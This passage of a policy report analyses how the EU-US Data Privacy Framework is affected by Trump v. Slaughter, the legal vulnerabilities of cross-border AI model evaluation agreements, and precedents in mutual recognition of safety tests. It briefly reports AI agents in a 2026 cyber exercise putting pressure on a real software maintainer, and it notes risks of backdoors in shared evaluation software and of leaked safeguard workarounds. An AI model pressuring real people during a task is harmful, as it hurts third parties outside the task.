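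| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews intelligence agencies and advises on the Review Court's judges | Disputed in court | Three members dismissed in early 2025; lawsuit unresolved in August 2026 |

The negotiators rebuilt the surveillance safeguards because American surveillance had brought down the two earlier agreements. They carried over FTC enforcement from Safe Harbor, and the Supreme Court later removed the protection on which that enforcement relied.

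### The case for withdrawal

noyb wrote to the Commission the day after the ruling, in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), and has called for an orderly withdrawal of the adequacy decision. Its argument about the FTC is simple. EU treaty law requires an independent supervisor, a foreign country must offer essentially equivalent protection, and the United States no longer has an independent supervisor for companies. The Commission cannot waive the requirement, because only a unanimous vote of the member states could change the treaties.

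Another argument for withdrawal is practical, because the Commission could set a date and give companies time to change their contracts. When the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, companies immediately lost their legal basis for transferring data. TACD (2026), a group of European and American consumer organisations, took a more cautious position on 9 July, asking the Commission to revoke the decision if it finds that American oversight is not independent enough.

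noyb also argues that the Review Court is independent only because of an executive order, which President Trump could change at any moment. That was true before *Slaughter*, and the General Court upheld the arrangement anyway. Its reasoning is harder to apply to the FTC. The General Court accepted a tribunal that the executive had created largely because nobody could dismiss its judges without a valid reason, and FTC commissioners have now lost exactly that protection.

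### The regulators' request for a review

The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, has asked for less than noyb. Its chair, Talus, wrote to the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, on 31 July (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). According to *EU Commission Is Asked to Reassess the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), she asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects how the framework operates and to share the results in good time.

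The request has a legal basis. The Commission is legally required to review an adequacy decision when circumstances change, and the letter pointed out that the decision mentions both the FTC's independence and the old limits on dismissing its commissioners. The Board did not say that the framework had become unlawful. But its members could still bring that question to court, because the Safe Harbor judgment requires that national regulators be able to do so when they have a well-founded complaint.

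A review might also help the framework. BBB National Programs' *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* (2026) argues that a fresh assessment would give the Commission better evidence for one of its main assumptions. Whether the review helps depends on what the Commission finds. The Commission could document that the FTC still enforces the rules, but this evidence would not restore the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

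### Why both governments say the framework still works

Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials from both governments defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said that the FTC remained "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law against companies that break their promises. The FTC's existing settlements with companies and its commitment letters to the European Commission remain in place.

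Greenstein added that few complaints should reach the FTC. A company must first respond to a complaint. The complaint can then go to an independent dispute body and after that to binding arbitration, so the FTC would mostly deal with companies that had ignored all of these steps.

The Commission's representative, Louisa Klingvall, said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, which was the subject of both earlier judgments. She described the Commission's review as an "ongoing assessment" that involves American officials.

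They have a good case that Europeans' data is no less safe in practice than it was before the ruling, but they have not answered the legal objection. European judges require a supervisor to be independent so that it will act impartially even when the government would prefer otherwise. Normal enforcement in the first few months cannot show how the FTC would treat a company close to the president. The 2010 judgment against Germany also makes it hard to argue that independence matters less on the commercial side.

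The Commission may have other reasons to wait. WSGR Data Advisor considers the Commission unlikely to suspend or repeal the framework in the current geopolitical climate. The Commission also left Safe Harbor in force despite having criticized it.

### Why the Review Court may be unaffected

noyb reads *Slaughter* as giving the president power over every executive body, which would include the Review Court. Christakis and colleagues disagree, for reasons that come from the Supreme Court's own opinion. The ruling limits what Congress can impose on a president, whereas the executive imposed the Review Court's rules on itself. The Supreme Court also expressly left open whether Congress may protect officials who act as judges outside the regular judiciary. Finally, it kept older precedents that allow such protection for "inferior officers", a category that in the three lawyers' view includes the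 Review Court's judges, because the attorney general appoints them to a narrow role.

The three lawyers have an interest in the answer because they proposed in 2022 that the United States create a body of this kind without a statute. But their reading of the ruling is persuasive. Verfassungsblog, which considers the framework in danger, agrees that *Slaughter* does not affect rules the executive imposes on itself.

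Many critics had wanted Congress to create the Review Court because a statute seemed more secure than an executive order. After *Slaughter*, the FTC has lost its statutory protection, while the Review Court still has its protection under the executive order. Christakis and colleagues conclude that the executive route was more resilient than people realised. The order would still give no protection against a president who decided to revoke it.

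The dismissals from the Oversight Board may show whether self-imposed rules restrain a president even while they are in force. The dismissed members say that President Trump violated one such rule, Executive Order 14086, by removing them. In August 2026 their case was on hold in an appeals court, which had been waiting for the *Slaughter* ruling.

### How an unrelated ruling can undermine an agreement

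The Supreme Court case was about how the US Constitution divides power between Congress and the president. It mattered in Europe because the Commission had relied on the rule that a president needed a good reason to dismiss an FTC commissioner. That rule no longer applies, even though nobody amended the framework or broke a promise made under it, and the people who negotiated it had no control over the case. A foreign government that relied on the independence of an American AI evaluator could lose that assurance in the same way.

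The loss is also harder to repair than most of the faults in Privacy Shield. Congress could have amended the surveillance statute that the Court of Justice objected to, but it cannot reenact the FTC's old protection, because the Supreme Court has held it unconstitutional. Verfassungsblog suggests that the president could restore the agency's independence by executive order, at least for the staff who handle European data. The FTC would then have the same kind of protection as the Review Court. But President Trump would have to limit a power he had just won in court, and Verfassungsblog describes the odds as low.

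The framework stays in force until the Commission suspends or repeals it or the EU's courts annul it, even if one of its assumptions fails. Almost five months after *Slaughter*, neither the Commission nor the courts had done so.

When Trump dismissed the two commissioners in March 2025, the head of an American think tank predicted that the loss of independence at the FTC and the Oversight Board "likely dooms" the Commission's decision, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks*. The Commission therefore had more than a year to prepare.

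### What companies are doing

Companies have continued to join the framework, which had more than 2,800 certified companies in October 2025, according to Allioui, and more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to Duball, an increase of about a third. This is weak evidence that companies expect the framework to last, because joining is useful for as long as it stands, and they can also sign standard contractual clauses, the template contracts that the Court of Justice upheld in 2020. WSGR Data Advisor recommends doing both.

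Those clauses may work better as a fallback than they did in 2020. Christakis and colleagues point out that the clauses never depended on the FTC, because European regulators supervise the company that sends the data. The surveillance limits in Executive Order 14086 also cover data sent under the clauses, and Europeans would keep access to the Review Court even if the Commission's decision fell, because the attorney general granted that access separately. If a court annulled the framework only because of the FTC, most transfers could probably continue. If the president revoked the order, the clauses would be at risk too.

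Even the more limited failure would cause some disruption. WSGR Data Advisor notes that companies using the clauses have generally assumed that the FTC is independent when assessing the risks of sending data to the United States, and that they should consider whether those assessments still hold.

Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July (Rath, *Datentransfers in die USA*, 2026). noyb had said that it would file within weeks if the Commission did not act (PPC Land, *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt*, 2026), but it had not filed by 19 November. Privacy Shield lasted four years and four days, so the Data Privacy Framework must survive until mid-July 2027 to outlast it.

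## Where a lawsuit or a surveillance dispute could hit an AI evaluation agreement

The EU's AI Act provides for mutual recognition only for certain AI products. It has no procedure for the EU AI Office to accept a foreign government's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. A binding agreement on such models would need a new legal basis, and a lawsuit could challenge that basis before anyone examined the quality of the tests. The arguments that defeated Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield would mostly be weaker against such an agreement, except where evaluators exchange personal data.

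### Foreign testing bodies under the AI Act

The Act's main product rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Some of these systems need a certificate from an approved testing organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, before they go on sale. *Article 39*, in the European Commission's amended text of July 2026, allows the EU to authorise testing bodies from another country to do this work. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". *Recital 127*, in the Act's preamble, links this to the EU's World Trade Organization (WTO) commitments and urges the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements.

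Article 39 requires less trust than a data adequacy decision. The foreign body checks a system against EU requirements, so the EU accepts the body's competence without accepting its home country's rules. Article 39 also applies to few systems, because developers assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act themselves. Outside testing is mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it.

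Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules and changed who is in charge of some assessments. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes the AI Office responsible for high-risk systems that need outside assessment and that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must give the testing to notified bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation". It is unclear whether a foreign body authorised under Article 39 counts as designated, and a competitor could take that question to court.

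A different part of the Act covers frontier models. *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute's copy) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluation (Article 92), and request corrective measures (Article 93), which can include withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

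None of these articles requires the EU to approve a frontier model before release, so a foreign approval would have no EU approval to replace. A foreign report could only support the developer's own evidence or make an AI Office evaluation unnecessary.

### How a foreign evaluation can still reach the AI Office

A lawsuit or surveillance dispute could most easily hit an evaluation agreement through the developer. Companies can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to have independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as test it themselves. They are exempt from outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified.

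An outside evaluator must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must not depend on the developer. The Code does not require evaluators to be European or private, so AISI or its American counterpart could qualify. The developer must send the AI Office any available report from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality duties allow. A developer that does not follow the Code can offer "alternative adequate means of compliance", which might include a foreign government's evaluation.

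In July 2026 the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring external evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It would score them on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. A high score could give a foreign institute's work some standing in Europe without a treaty, though the AI Office could presumably change the criteria on its own.

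The AI Office can also rely on a foreign report when deciding what to test. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's amended text, the office "may" evaluate a model to assess compliance if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. If country A's report on model M answers the office's questions, the office can choose not to run a test. This requires no new power, and the office can reverse its choice the next day.

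Finally, the European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, would create two difficulties for a foreign institute. First, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and both AISI and the American centre get access to models through agreements with developers. Second, experts must keep what they learn confidential, which a government employee may be unable to promise if ministers or intelligence agencies at home can demand the information.

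### What a binding commitment would require

The EU would probably need a treaty to oblige the AI Office to accept foreign evaluations. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, which represents the member states, authorises negotiations and concludes the agreement. The European Parliament would almost certainly have to consent. The treaty would bind the EU's institutions and take precedence over the AI Act, so it could supply the power that the Act lacks.

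A Commission decision would be quicker, but the Commission can act only within the powers EU law gives it. Data protection law expressly allows it to decide that another country protects data adequately, but the AI Act gives it no similar power over frontier models. Parliament and the Council would first have to amend the Act.

The AI Office could instead sign a memorandum with a foreign institute, but even an informal arrangement can be challenged in court. In 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's conclusion of a competition agreement with the United States because the Commission had no authority to conclude it alone. In 2016 the Court applied similar reasoning to a non-binding text with Switzerland because the Commission had signed it without the Council's approval. Both rulings concerned the Commission's authority, not the foreign partner's trustworthiness. The defect in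 the American agreement was easy to repair, and the Council approved the agreement the following year.

A memorandum that only arranged meetings and exchanges of methods would carry little risk, but one that committed the EU to a policy of relying on American evaluations would carry much more.

### Who could sue in the EU

Member states and EU institutions can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision without showing that it harmed them. Companies and individuals can sue only if the decision is addressed to them or they show that it affects them directly and, in most cases, individually. M's developer could sue if the Commission rejected A's report and restricted M. A competitor would find it harder to meet this test, and an ordinary user would almost certainly fail it. Governments, companies and individuals usually have two months to sue.

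Schrems got around this obstacle by complaining to a national regulator, and the case then went to a national court and on to the Court of Justice. That route is largely closed for frontier models because the Commission alone enforces the rules on them, so a user has no national regulator to take to court. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission, which must hear their views before it closes proceedings that began with their complaint.

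Approved consumer organisations can also enforce the AI Act through collective lawsuits, and noyb has had that approval since 2024. Suppose such an organisation sues M's developer in Ireland for failing to evaluate the model properly, and the developer replies that the Commission formally accepted A's report. An Irish judge who doubts that the acceptance was lawful must refer the question to the Court of Justice, because only the EU courts can declare an EU decision invalid. The organisation would still have to show that the breach harmed or could harm consumers, which is harder than showing that a company sent someone's data abroad.

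If the AI Office had relied on the report only informally, the judge would have no EU decision to strike down and would decide only whether the developer had met its obligations.

The EU's Court of Justice can block a treaty before it takes effect. Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties, and if the Court says no, the agreement cannot take effect until the parties amend it. The draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data failed this way after the Court had considered it for more than two years. A similar delay would be harmful, but less so than a later annulment, because nobody would depend on the agreement yet.

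### Which arguments from the data cases carry over

The "essentially equivalent" test comes from data protection law, and the AI Act sets no such test for frontier models. Article 39 of the Act uses "equivalent" to describe a testing body's compliance with EU requirements, so a judge could examine the body without studying its country's surveillance laws. EU judges usually give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions. They would have more reason to examine A's laws if the agreement declared A's whole system equivalent to the EU's.

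That discretion depends on the Commission using competent advice. In 1991 the Court invalidated the Commission's refusal to let a Munich university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, partly because the expert group the Commission had relied on lacked the necessary technical knowledge. The Commission had always followed that group's opinions. The AI Office would be open to the same objection if it routinely adopted A's conclusions without checking that A's evaluators were competent.

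The argument that oversight isn't independent would be weaker against an AI evaluation agreement than it was against the data agreements. The EU treaties require independent supervisors for data protection, but the AI Act mainly concerns evaluators' independence from developers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body, so a claimant would struggle to argue that A's evaluator must be independent of A's government. A ruling like *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the US president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, would therefore matter less unless the agreement made independence from government a condition.

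The right to a remedy would mainly help developers, because a company facing a fine has a right to know the evidence against it, while most people have no right under the Act to have a particular model tested. The EU lost a case on this point after it froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the freeze because the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations. The Commission could lose for the same reason if it restricted M based on a classified finding from A.

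The European Commission's rules of July 2026 make this conflict likely. The Commission must give the company every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential details removed, and at least 21 days to respond. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under strict conditions. Anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for the proceedings agrees to this access, although the Commission can withhold material in exceptional circumstances. A foreign evaluator might refuse to send its full report on those terms.

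The duty to keep reviewing carries over best, because models change faster than laws. Under the Code, a developer must update its report to the AI Office when a change in the model's abilities seriously undermines the safety case, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If the Commission accepted A's evaluation of "M" without specifying a version, that acceptance could soon cover a model that nobody in A had tested.

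The amended AI Act leaves data protection law in force, so every argument from the data cases applies to evaluations that contain personal data. Individuals can sue the Commission over transfers of their data. In January 2025 the General Court ordered it to pay a German man €400 because a Commission website had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States without adequate safeguards. A similar claim over test records could establish that evaluators had been exchanging them unlawfully, even if the damages were small.

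### Weak points in American law

A president can make an evaluation agreement without the Senate, and a later president can usually withdraw from it the same way. Such an agreement cannot override a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not on his own authority turn an international obligation into domestic law binding on Texas courts.

Congress would probably have to act before an American agency could adopt foreign verdicts automatically. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may not hand its decisions to an outside body unless Congress has authorised it, though the agency may still get facts and advice from outsiders. It would therefore be legally safer for an American regulator to use a British test score as evidence than to treat a British decision as final. This problem is still distant,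 because the US government's testing centre does not license models.

Countries that rely on the centre's evaluations face the more immediate risk. The centre still rested on decisions by the executive branch when a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish it in law. A commerce secretary can rename or reorganise such a body without asking Congress or a foreign partner. ABC News reported in 2026 that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House.

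The centre's leaders had no fixed, protected terms like those of the trade commissioners, so *Slaughter* took no protection away from them. But the ruling makes it harder to protect them in future. Congress could establish the centre by statute, but a clause preventing the president from dismissing its head might be unconstitutional if that person exercised executive power. A partner that wants an American evaluator insulated from the White House may have to settle for rules the executive imposes on itself.

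### Britain's lack of power to compel

The UK's Conservative government announced its institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper it presented to Parliament. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and later renamed it. The new government also promised to strengthen the institute and to set binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful AI.

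AISI still depends on developers' cooperation. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU's Code, the Code's drafters praised AISI for recruiting leading experts even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Even a partner that fully trusts AISI's reports might therefore not receive one for the model it needs to assess.

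AISI's weak powers protect it from some lawsuits. Its reports do not allow or forbid anyone to sell a model, so a British court would have little to overturn. But if Britain signed a treaty promising a report on every frontier model, one developer's refusal to cooperate could put the country in breach. The treaty itself would not compel developers to cooperate, because treaties do not change British law until Parliament legislates. Without that legislation, Britain could safely promise only to share the evaluations it manages to carry out.

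### World trade rules

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to accept each other's conformity assessments whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. It also bars them from treating suppliers from one member country worse than those from another in a comparable situation. If B accepted reports from A but refused even to consider an equally competent evaluator in country C, C's government could complain.

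B would have reasonable defences. It could argue that it could not verify the competence of C's evaluator, or that accepting C's results would endanger national security. It might also argue that the agreement does not apply, because it covers goods and most customers use frontier models as an online service. The WTO's services agreement has its own rule against discriminatory recognition, which requires countries to give others a chance to negotiate similar treatment. But that rule was written mainly for licensing service suppliers, such as accountants, and fits model testing poorly.

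A WTO case is unlikely to end an agreement quickly. Only governments can bring one, and the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore stall the ruling by appealing, unless both sides have joined a separate appeals arrangement, as the EU and China have. Discrimination is more serious as a political problem, because an agreement among allies gives excluded countries a reason to retaliate.

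### What a second regulator needs to see

B's regulator cannot check A's report from the final score alone, because scoring choices can change what the score means. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous requests during tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, but a regulator that did not know about it might conclude that the model had demonstrated more than it did.

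| Material | What B can check | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and scoring rules | Whether the test measures the right ability | Hazardous instructions or secret knowledge about weapons |
| Transcripts of the model's attempts | Whether a failure came from the model or from faulty test software | Personal data and the developer's trade secrets |
| Hazardous findings | How serious the danger is | Unrepaired software flaws and ways around safeguards |
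| Access to the unfiltered model | Whether the result can be repeated | Unreleased technology, source code or model weights |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's filters.

The EU's Code indicates how many transcripts a regulator might receive. Developers must provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If a software fault spoiled one attempt in ten, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples showed it. B would need 29 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spoiled attempt.

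Larger samples of transcripts expose more people's data. When models use the open internet during tests, a transcript can include whatever they read about real people. In the cyber exercise of summer 2026, AI agents put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project, and a full record would include the maintainer's correspondence. Evaluators could remove names before sending transcripts abroad, but they might also remove details B needs to understand what happened.

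### The timing of disclosure

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network. An institute would first ask whether sharing the information would build trust, capacity or consensus. It would then ask whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone develop dangerous capabilities or threaten national security.

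Thurnherr concluded that the institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents by default, and decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results released after a model is on the market. Thurnherr advised against routinely sharing results before release, early access to models, or developers' secrets such as weights, though the institutes might share some of these with a trusted ally.

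This is a sensible way to limit leaks, but it conflicts with the main purpose of recognition. B's regulator needs A's results before M goes on sale in B, and developers often release a model in many countries on the same day. If A waits until after release, B can use the report only to decide whether M should stay on the market. An agreement that covers testing before release would therefore suit a few close allies better than the whole Network.

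Thurnherr also warned that developers might withhold information from an institute that shared it too widely, especially if the institute could not compel them to provide it. An agreement to share evaluations could therefore reduce the number available to share. The federal Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for American officials to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. The easiest solution is for the developer to consent to sharing in advance, which gives it some control over which governments see the results.

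### An "adequate" level of confidentiality

*Article 78* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in foreign countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Those arrangements must guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality".

A developer could base a lawsuit on either phrase. AISI and the American centre evaluate models but do not regulate them, so a developer could argue that the article does not allow the Commission to send the developer's secrets to either body. It could also argue that confidentiality in A is not "adequate" if A's intelligence agencies can read the material. The Court of Justice might interpret "adequate" less strictly for trade secrets than it did for privacy, but EU law protects both, and a large developer could afford a long lawsuit.

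Developers would not win every lawsuit over disclosed trade secrets. Margoni and King (2026) point out that Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets only within the limits of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits some disclosures in the public interest. Disclosing secrets to warn of an imminent danger would be easier to defend than routinely transferring complete test files.

### How a surveillance dispute could begin

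A dispute could start with the tests. If the AI Office examines a model on servers in the United States, the office's prompts might reveal which parts of Europe's power grid its experts consider vulnerable. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests, but it cannot release an American company from a surveillance order. US agencies might still be able to obtain the prompts if the law at issue in the Privacy Shield case covers the developer or its cloud provider. Running the model on European servers would reduce this risk but might require the developer to send its weights abroad.

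Secret information can also make an evaluation harder to share. AISI considers it an advantage that government evaluators can use national security information in their tests, but a foreign regulator may then receive a conclusion without the facts behind it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive information that a partner could leak, and that someone could hide a backdoor in software the partners build together. Their paper is about rivals such as the United States and China, but these risks could also affect allies, since they spy on each other too.

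The EU's Code normally requires developers to give the AI Office unredacted reports, but it lets them remove whatever a national security law requires them to remove. If the US government classified the most serious finding about an American model, the developer could leave that finding out of its report and still comply with the Code.

Unrepaired software flaws would be especially contentious. Under the US government's published 2017 policy on whether to disclose such flaws, agreements with foreign partners can restrict disclosure. A secrecy clause in an evaluation agreement could therefore delay a warning to the software's maker. If criminals then used the flaw against hospitals in B, B's government would have to explain why it had agreed to the clause.

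### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what a regulator can demand from a foreign developer. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, bars each government from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition of selling its software. It allows access for specific investigations and inspections if the authorities protect the code from unauthorised disclosure.

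A law that required every developer to hand over its code before release would be easier to challenge under such a clause than a request about one suspicious model. The Commission's power under Article 92 is closer to the second case, because each request must state its purpose and reasons. It is less clear whether model weights count as source code. Weights come from training rather than being written by programmers, but a developer could argue that handing them over reveals at least as much as handing over source code.

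Recognition could reduce these conflicts, because B would have less need to demand the code if it trusted A's test. But the exception for investigations may not cover passing the code on. If A obtained M's code in an investigation and sent it to B, the developer could complain that the exception was meant to give the code only to A.

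## What other regimes for accepting foreign safety tests show

Governments have accepted each other's chemical safety tests since 1981, and they have tried similar arrangements for medicines, electrical goods, secure software and aircraft. The arrangements that lasted generally left the final decision with the importing country and gave it a way to keep checking its partner. European regulators had gradually done less of this checking before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and afterwards they resumed their own testing.

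### Chemical safety data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show regulators how the chemical affects rats, fish and soil. Repeating those studies in every country would be slow and expensive and would kill more animals. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, avoid this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A government in the system must accept a foreign study if the laboratory followed two sets of OECD rules. The Test Guidelines describe how to run the experiment, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover the laboratory's staff, equipment, records and reports.

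Under the 1981 decision, as quoted in a later OECD document, test results "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment", but each government still makes the assessment itself. In 2003, for example, the EU decided to ban the weedkiller atrazine because too much of it was reaching groundwater, while American regulators decided to keep it on sale. Neither had to reject the other's laboratory work to reach its own conclusion.

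Each country inspects its own laboratories, and governments rely on one another's inspections under terms set by a 1989 decision, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). The OECD also arranges an on-site evaluation of every national inspection programme once a decade. A Japanese regulator therefore does not need to visit a laboratory in Brazil, as long as it trusts Brazil's inspectors.

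Inspections are necessary because laboratories have cheated. LIMSWiki's *Good laboratory practice* traces the American laboratory rules of 1978 to a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory that had invented results. A good test method does not stop a laboratory from inventing data, so laboratories must now keep their raw records for inspectors to compare with the final report. Transcripts of AI evaluations could serve the same purpose, but no international system of inspectors exists to read them.

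The system opened to non-members in 1997 and now covers 38 OECD members and seven other countries, including Argentina, Brazil and India. The OECD estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year. But the OECD runs the system, and its estimate depends on how many tests governments would otherwise have made companies repeat, which nobody can observe. Even if the true figure is half that, companies have a strong reason to defend the system.

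### The 1998 EU–US agreement

The EU and the United States signed a much broader Mutual Recognition Agreement on 18 May 1998. The text published by NIST has a general framework and six annexes, which cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices.

For most of these products, each side kept its own technical rules but agreed to let approved bodies on the other side check compliance with them. A German laboratory could certify a telephone for the American market by testing it against American rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005) explain in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* that this saves less than it seems to. The laboratory has to learn two sets of rules, and the manufacturer may still pay for two tests and run two production lines.

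An annex's success depended largely on whether the responsible regulator and the companies it regulated wanted it. The telecommunications industry was keen, and in 1998 the Federal Communications Commission, which had previously certified all new equipment itself, began to let private laboratories do so.

The annex on electrical safety went badly. It would have required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, to accept laboratories chosen by European governments, and no American group pressed OSHA to do so. American manufacturers had nothing to gain because they could already sell in Europe without an outside test, and the laboratories that OSHA had approved would have faced new competitors. By May 2002, a trade publication was reporting that the EU was about to withdraw from the annex.

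The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was responsible for the annexes on medicines and medical devices, had a different objection, which was that it did not want to answer for a dangerous product that somebody else had checked. In its rule implementing the agreement, published in the Federal Register (1998), the FDA said only that the importing authority "may normally endorse" foreign inspection reports, and only from authorities it had itself found equivalent. The FDA now says the medicines annex "was never fully implemented". The devices annex covered bandages and other lower-risk products. Officials were still working on it in December 2002, more than four years after the signing, according to a progress report that the FDA helped write.

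According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, American trade officials pushed for the agreement, while the FDA and OSHA obstructed it where they thought it would compromise their work. No clause could have forced the agencies to cooperate in good faith. *Title 21* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the American rules for the two FDA annexes, has separate sections on preserving each regulator's authority, suspending recognition and ending the agreement. The FDA didn't need to use any of these provisions, because it could avoid finding anyone equivalent.

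The European Commission reviewed its experience in 2004 and concluded that traditional agreements of this kind had proved unattainable. It preferred agreements between countries whose technical rules were already equivalent or, ideally, identical. Countries are some way from meeting that condition for AI, since few governments have set any technical threshold for frontier models.

### The second attempt at medicine inspections

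The EU and the United States replaced the medicines annex in 2017. The new version covers factory inspections, in which officials check things like cleanliness, record-keeping and protection against contamination. It does not require either side to approve a medicine that the other has approved.

This time each regulator had to prove its competence before anyone relied on it. The legal text, published by the European Union, calls the European check an "equivalence assessment" and the American one a "capability assessment", so neither side had to adopt the other's legal test. Both sides can repeat their assessments. By March 2017 the FDA had observed 14 audits of European inspectorates, according to BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other's GMP Inspections*. In one, Norwegian and British officials audited Sweden's inspectors.

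The FDA then recognised the EU's national authorities one by one. It started on 1 November 2017 with a group including France, Italy and Spain, reached Germany in June 2019 and finished with Slovakia on 11 July 2019, 617 days after the start. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) gives the dates. An authority that was not ready delayed only its own recognition. But companies had to keep retesting American medicines imported into the EU until Slovakia joined.

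Recognition could also be partial. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that the agency accepts Malta's inspections of factories making human medicines, except those making sterile or biological products. From Slovakia, it accepts only inspections of plants that make a single, chemically synthesised ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. The 1998 annex also allowed limits by type of inspection or product, but the two sides never fully implemented it.

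Both sides kept the right to inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, though they expect to use it only in exceptional cases. They left out vaccines and blood plasma products at first but could add them later. In May 2023 they extended the agreement to veterinary medicines, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities in May 2026. Since October 2025, European regulators have also been able to decide case by case whether to use FDA inspections of factories in other countries, such as India or China.

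The agreement kept working during a trade dispute. On 1 June 2018, the day new American tariffs on European steel took effect, the FDA recognised the authorities of Ireland and Lithuania. The agency had its own reason to continue. Shipments of products it regulates had risen from 500,000 in 1970 to 3.7 million in 1996, and its officials told Shaffer in 2001 that recognition would free inspectors for riskier work elsewhere, such as inspecting surgical gloves from Malaysia. An AI evaluator with a small budget might have a similar reason to keep an agreement going when politicians lose interest.

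### Certificates for secure software

Common Criteria is an international method for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. An independent, licensed laboratory evaluates the product and a national body then issues the certificate, according to the Common Criteria organisation. Other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept that certificate. The arrangement had 33 participants by December 2024, when Jordan and Belgium joined (Common Criteria's *News and Events*). Both joined as "consuming" participants, which accept certificates without issuing any (Common Criteria India's *International Partners*), so a country can take part without an evaluator of its own.

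A certificate usually states an evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At the lowest level, the laboratory mainly checks that the security functions work as described. At higher levels, it gets more access to the design and source code, and the highest level requires mathematical proof that parts of the design are sound.

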